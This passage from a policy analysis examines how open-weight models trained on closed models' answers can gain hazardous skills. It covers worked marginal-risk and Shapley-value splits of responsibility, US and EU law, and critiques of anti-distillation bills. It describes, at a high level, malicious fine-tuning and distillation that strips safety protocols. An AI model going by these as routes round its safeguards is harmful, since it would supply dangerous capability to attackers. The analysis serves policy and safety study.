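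student's score = 42 + 0.25 × (teacher's score − 42)

A teacher that scored 82 would bring the student to 52, and one that scored 94 would bring it to the threshold of 55. The share may change, so the evaluator should repeat the training with several older teachers and check whether the formula predicts the results. Even if it does, the formula is only a guide to the margin the developer needs. A benchmark with a maximum score of 100 also cannot show how far future teachers will exceed today's.

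The helpful-only result is a second, cruder forecast, because the chemistry study suggests that a newer teacher with safeguards may later produce a score that requires a helpful-only teacher today. In the example, the developer would therefore have reason to treat 58 as a plausible future result, even if it fully trusts today's safeguards.

Attackers may well have better open models by then and not bother with an old one, but every developer could use the same argument to justify its next release. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open releases could gradually reach a dangerous level even if no single one adds much. They recommend considering a model's absolute capability as well as its improvement over existing models.

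## Dividing responsibility between the open release and the closed API

The developer of an open-weight model can argue that its release adds little because similar models are already available, and the developer of a closed model can argue that the answers it sells are harmless until someone trains an open model on them. If both arguments are accepted, neither developer is held responsible for the capability that comes from combining their products.

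### Three positions

Few people name one responsible party outright, so their positions are clearest from what they ask each developer to do.

One position is that the open model's developer should bear most of the responsibility, because it cannot recall the weights and nobody monitors a model that runs on private hardware. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss and Tse and colleagues' framework for Z.AI both reflect this view, because they make malicious fine-tuning part of the release decision. The main objection is that the developer cannot know how good other companies' models will become as teachers.

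Another position is that the closed API's developer should bear the burden, because the API supplies the skill the open model lacks and the developer can still change it. Glukhov and colleagues ask providers of closed models to control access and monitor users. In a September advisory, the NSA, FBI and CISA asked American AI companies to watch for anomalous accounts, subtly alter the outputs they give suspected distillers, and share intelligence with each other, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns*. The objection is that many of the answers useful to distillers are harmless by any ordinary standard, so withholding them hurts honest customers.

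A third position is that the open release and the closed API create the risk jointly. Jones and colleagues showed that two models can each pass a safety test and still complete a harmful task together, so neither developer can establish safety by testing only its own model. CNAS similarly concludes that no single company or agency has enough visibility, authority or incentive to stop the extraction campaigns. It refers to developers of closed models, cloud providers and the government, but assigns no role to the developer of the open model used as the student.

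The third position describes the mechanism best, but in practice, if everyone is responsible for a risk, each party can wait for another to reduce it.

### How marginal risk excuses both parties

Written as a formula, marginal risk compares two situations:

marginal risk of X = risk with X and everything else available − risk with everything else alone

This is a sensible basis for a release decision, because withholding a model that would not change what attackers can do deprives honest users of it without making anyone safer. But the result depends on what "everything else" includes, and each developer can choose a list that favours its own product.

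A developer can underestimate the risk its model adds by testing it without the other developer's model. The open model's developer tests its model without a closed teacher, the closed model's developer tests its API without an open student, and both find little danger. Leaving out the other model is a mistake because both are available and can be used together.

The other way is to include substitutes. If two open models work equally well as the student, removing either one alone changes nothing, so each has a marginal risk of zero even though removing both would prevent the harm. Closed developers can make the same argument when a customer they ban can move to a competitor. This calculation is correct for each developer's separate decision but is a poor guide to what the developers should do as a group.

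### A worked example

Suppose that a test of some hazardous skill gives these invented scores, and that harm rises in proportion to the score.

| What a person has | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither product | 0 |
| Open model alone | 20 |
| Guarded API alone | 10 |
| Both, with the open model trained on the API's answers | 50 |

A simple way to assign blame is to remove one product and see how far the score falls. Without the open model, it falls from 50 to 10, so the open release is responsible for 40 points, or 80% of the total. Without the API, it falls from 50 to 20, so the API is responsible for 30 points, or 60%. These shares add up to 70 points rather than 50 because 20 points require both products, and the method counts them twice. Adding the scores for each product alone assigns only 30 points and leaves the joint 20 unassigned.

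The Shapley value, named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, avoids both faults. It imagines the products arriving one after the other, records how much each adds on arrival, and averages over every possible order:

| Order of arrival | Added by the open model | Added by the API |
|---|---|---|
| Open model first | 20 | 50 − 20 = 30 |
| API first | 50 − 10 = 40 | 10 |
| Average | 30 | 20 |

The shares now add up to 50. With only two parties, the method gives each its separate score plus half of the joint 20 points.

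The split is sensitive to how one describes the situation, as three variations show.

| Variation | Open model | API | Third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 30 | 20 | – |
| A second, equally good open model exists | 13.3 | 23.3 | 13.3 (second open model) |
| The calculation includes the attacker, without whom there is no harm | 16.7 | 11.7 | 21.7 (attacker) |
| Scores of 20 or less do no harm | 25 | 25 | – |

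In the first variation, the open developer's share falls by more than half because a competitor published a similar model, even though the developer's own model and conduct have not changed. The method still assigns the developer some responsibility, whereas its marginal risk would be zero. With ten equal open models, each would have a share of about 2 points and the API about 28.

The last variation may be the most realistic for a weapon that either works or does not. In that case, removing either product prevents all the harm, so the difference between their separate scores no longer matters.

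### What the split leaves out

A Shapley value measures contribution, which is only one possible basis for responsibility. In the variation that includes the attacker, the attacker's share of the harm is 43%, less than the two companies' combined share. Few people would accept that as a judgement of guilt, because the attacker causes the harm deliberately.

The split also leaves out which developer can act most cheaply. Suppose the API's developer could bring the joint score down from 50 to 30 by checking the identity of customers who ask about one narrow subject, at a cost of $1 million a year. The open model's developer could achieve the same reduction by retraining without hazardous material, for $20 million. It would make sense for the API's developer to act, even though its share is smaller. The shares could still help decide who pays. If the two divided the bill 30 to 20, the open model's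 developer would contribute $600,000.

The open model's developer has several ways to reduce the combined risk from the two models before release, but almost none afterwards, when only the closed model's developer can still do much. This argues for asking more of the open developer before release and more of the closed developer afterwards, however responsibility is divided overall.

Responsibility depends partly on what each developer could have foreseen. A company that launches a much stronger closed API can test its model as a teacher for every open model already published. It therefore has more opportunity to discover the combined risk than the company that released the student a year earlier, which could not have tested it with a teacher that did not yet exist.

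The benefits of each product are also missing. Researchers who need to run a model on confidential data may have no substitute for open weights, and an honest chemist may find nothing as good as the API's answers. A sound decision would compare the harm each restriction prevents with the benefits these people would lose.

### How replaceable each part is

The worked example assumes that only one closed model could have taught the student. Whether that is true depends largely on how far open models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI put the lag at about four months in May 2026, and in July the UK AI Security Institute estimated it at four to seven months on cyber tasks.

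If those figures hold, an open-weight model will match today's best closed model within months, and anyone willing to wait can use it as the teacher instead. Suppose an open teacher would bring the student in the example to 45. The closed API would then add only 5 points, and the Shapley split between open models as a group and the API would be 42.5 to 7.5.

A closed model's contribution is therefore partly that open models gain the capability sooner, but a delay of a few months can be useful. Software companies can find and fix many flaws in that time if they have the stronger model first. Biological defences, such as new vaccines, usually take longer to develop and distribute, so the same delay may help less against biological threats.

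The lag is also an imperfect measure of whether an open teacher can replace a closed one. Two models with the same score may not produce equally useful training data, and neither figure is specific to biology. In *CyberForge*, the largest student made nearly half its gain without a closed teacher, which suggests that open models can replace some but not all of a closed teacher's contribution.

Excusing closed APIs because open models are only slightly behind is also circular. Open models may be close behind partly because their developers trained them on closed models' answers. CNAS warns that once one Chinese developer has absorbed a closed model's skill, others can freely distill from that developer's model. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* calls this a "distillation cascade". An open model used as a teacher might then pass on skill that originally came from a closed API.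 An attacker today may easily replace the API with an open model, but several years without the API might leave open models much weaker than they would otherwise be.

Open models are replaceable in the same way. If the best existing open model would score 48 points with a given teacher and a new one would score 50, publishing the new one adds 2 points. A model well ahead of other open models would add much more. Because small additions accumulate, Wallace and colleagues recommended considering absolute capability as well.

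### Duties in American policy

American policy places most of the blame on a third party, the foreign company that does the distilling. The White House's April memorandum, known as NSTM-4, went to the heads of federal departments and agencies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. Just Security reports that it commits the administration to sharing information with American AI companies, helping those companies coordinate, developing best practices with them, and exploring ways to hold foreign actors accountable. ASIS International quotes a safety warning from Michael Kratsios, who signed the memorandum, that distillers can "deliberately strip security protocols from the resulting models". But none of the four commitments requires a closed model's developer to prevent harvesting or an open model's developer to test for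 it.

Congress has considered going further. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, H.R. 8283, on 15 April to protect "closed-source, American-owned" models. A week later the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 43 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. Under the bill, as Just Security explains it, the executive branch would have to:

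- Identify within 180 days the "entities of concern" that have extracted American models' capabilities, along with those that supply them with fraudulent accounts
- Publish a list of the attackers, and report to Congress with annual updates for three years
- Decide whether to add them to the Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations on it
- Set up a voluntary, confidential channel through which model owners can share information with the government

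The president could also block the attackers' property but would not have to. Just Security defends that discretion because a government can bargain with a sanction it has not yet imposed.

H.R. 8283 does not appear to have become law. Hansen (2026) was still urging its passage on 15 November in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, and there is no sign that either chamber had passed it by early December. A related Senate bill, the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (BLADE Act), dates from 5 August. It would have the Commerce and Treasury departments impose export controls and financial sanctions on listed distillers, according to Nextgov's *Tech Bills of the Week* (2026).

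Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that lawmakers circulated wording from the BLADE Act in November for possible inclusion in the annual defence bill. By early December, congressional leaders had cleared three measures for that bill, all on chips and chip-making equipment, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Eastland mentions no distillation measure. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

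The executive branch can use the Entity List without a new law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote in July that sanctions and listings would be "on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation (The Straits Times). Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the government had listed no company over distillation by mid-October. Listing a company might not cut off its access to closed models. CNAS pointed out in June that the Commerce Department did not treat answering API requests as a controlled export.

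In November, the department tightened its rules on renting computing power remotely. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes a licence requirement that also covers computing used to train or supply models for Chinese entities. It applies above a threshold equal to roughly 750 of Nvidia's H200 chips. *CyberForge* trained each student model on a single H200, far below that threshold.

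These measures could make industrial campaigns more expensive, but they mostly don't address the threat of one person seeking a hazardous skill. An American or European who distilled a closed model to help build a weapon would presumably not be an "entity of concern" under H.R. 8283. Other laws would forbid the weapon, but the bill would not require either developer to make the weapon harder to build.

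### European duties and terms of service

The EU AI Act comes closer to joint responsibility, because its main safety duties depend on a model's risk and apply whether the weights are open or closed. A provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must evaluate the model, reduce the risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Open-source providers are exempt from some documentation duties, but only if their models do not pose systemic risk. The developer of a frontier API and the developer of a frontier open model could therefore both have duties concerning the same harm.

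The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, although the European Commission can designate smaller models. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a 30-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens would use

6 × (30 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 2.7 × 10²⁴

This is about a quarter of the threshold, so a model as large as the one that nearly matched its closed teacher at software repair could fall outside the strictest duties unless the Commission designated it.

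The person who trains the student is even less likely to be covered. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. The amount of computing is evidently a poor guide to how dangerous a modification is. One pass through the chemistry study's 9.7 million tokens with a 70-billion-parameter student takes about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations, which is around 1/500,000 of the threshold if the original was trained on 15 trillion tokens.

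Using distillation to replicate a leading model without permission breaches AI companies' terms of service, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. A developer can close the account of a customer who does this, but its contract does not normally bind other people who later download the student model. The Straits Times also notes that distillation is not illegal in itself, though CNAS thinks that using fraudulent credentials for it may be a crime. Open-weight licences can prohibit harmful uses too, but the developers who issue them have no account to close and often no way of learning about a breach.

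### Whether distillation rules protect incumbents

Critics object that rules against distillation may mainly protect the leading closed developers from cheaper competition. The Straits Times describes those developers' concern that imitations could undercut them on price and draw customers away. The politicians behind the bills are also open about the economic purpose. Senator Andy Kim, one of the BLADE Act's sponsors, said the act protects "both our competitive edge against China and our national security" (Office of Senator Andy Kim's *Senators Kim and Hagerty Lead Colleagues in Introducing Bill* (2026)).

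The dispute is partly about who owns the knowledge in a model. LawAI objects to the assumption that distillation is theft, and Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, calls ownership of the data in AI systems a fraught question. Closed developers trained their own models partly on other people's work, which weakens their claim to exclusive ownership.

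Other criticism concerns how H.R. 8283 defines the offence. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the bill's aim but wants changes so that it does not discourage legitimate research or slow innovation. A Taiwanese news article by 何 (2026), *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, raises similar concerns. The bill relies heavily on breaches of terms of service, which are private contracts that differ between companies and can change often. A closed developer could in effect widen the grounds for federal sanctions by rewriting its terms. The article also reports concern that the government could put companies on the attackers list based on AI companies' claims, without independently verifying them. Proposed remedies include a published summary of the evidence for each accusation and explicit protection for open-source development and safety research.

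Another remedy would limit the offence to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. That would protect ordinary competitors and researchers much better, but it would exclude someone who opens one account in their own name and collects a few thousand chemistry answers, which is the most important case for hazardous skill. Basing the offence on violations of the terms of service could cover that person, but it would also cover many harmless users. A law against distillation is therefore poorly suited to this threat, and checks on access to particular hazardous subjects would probably work better.

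Supporters of the bills reply that slowing foreign copying has safety benefits of its own. Hansen argues that it would give the United States more time to develop its models safely, and FDD Action (2026) argues that it would close a loophole in chip export controls. Sanctions would also burden companies uninvolved in the copying. Just Security accepts that cloud providers would have to screen customers more closely and that sanctions would raise hard questions for American firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models. Anysphere, for example, based a version of its coding tool Cursor on a Moonshot model (PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*).

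Closed developers' interest in limiting competition is a reason to examine each rule separately. H.R. 8283 would apply whether the distiller copied a model's customer-service manner or its skill at finding software flaws, and it would not protect American open-weight models. Those features suit the aims of commercial and strategic competition better than those of biological or cyber safety. A rule requiring identity checks on all customers who ask about a narrow area of chemistry would do much less to shield closed developers from competitors. Developers of open models have an interest too, since they gain if regulators treat the API as the only source of the danger.
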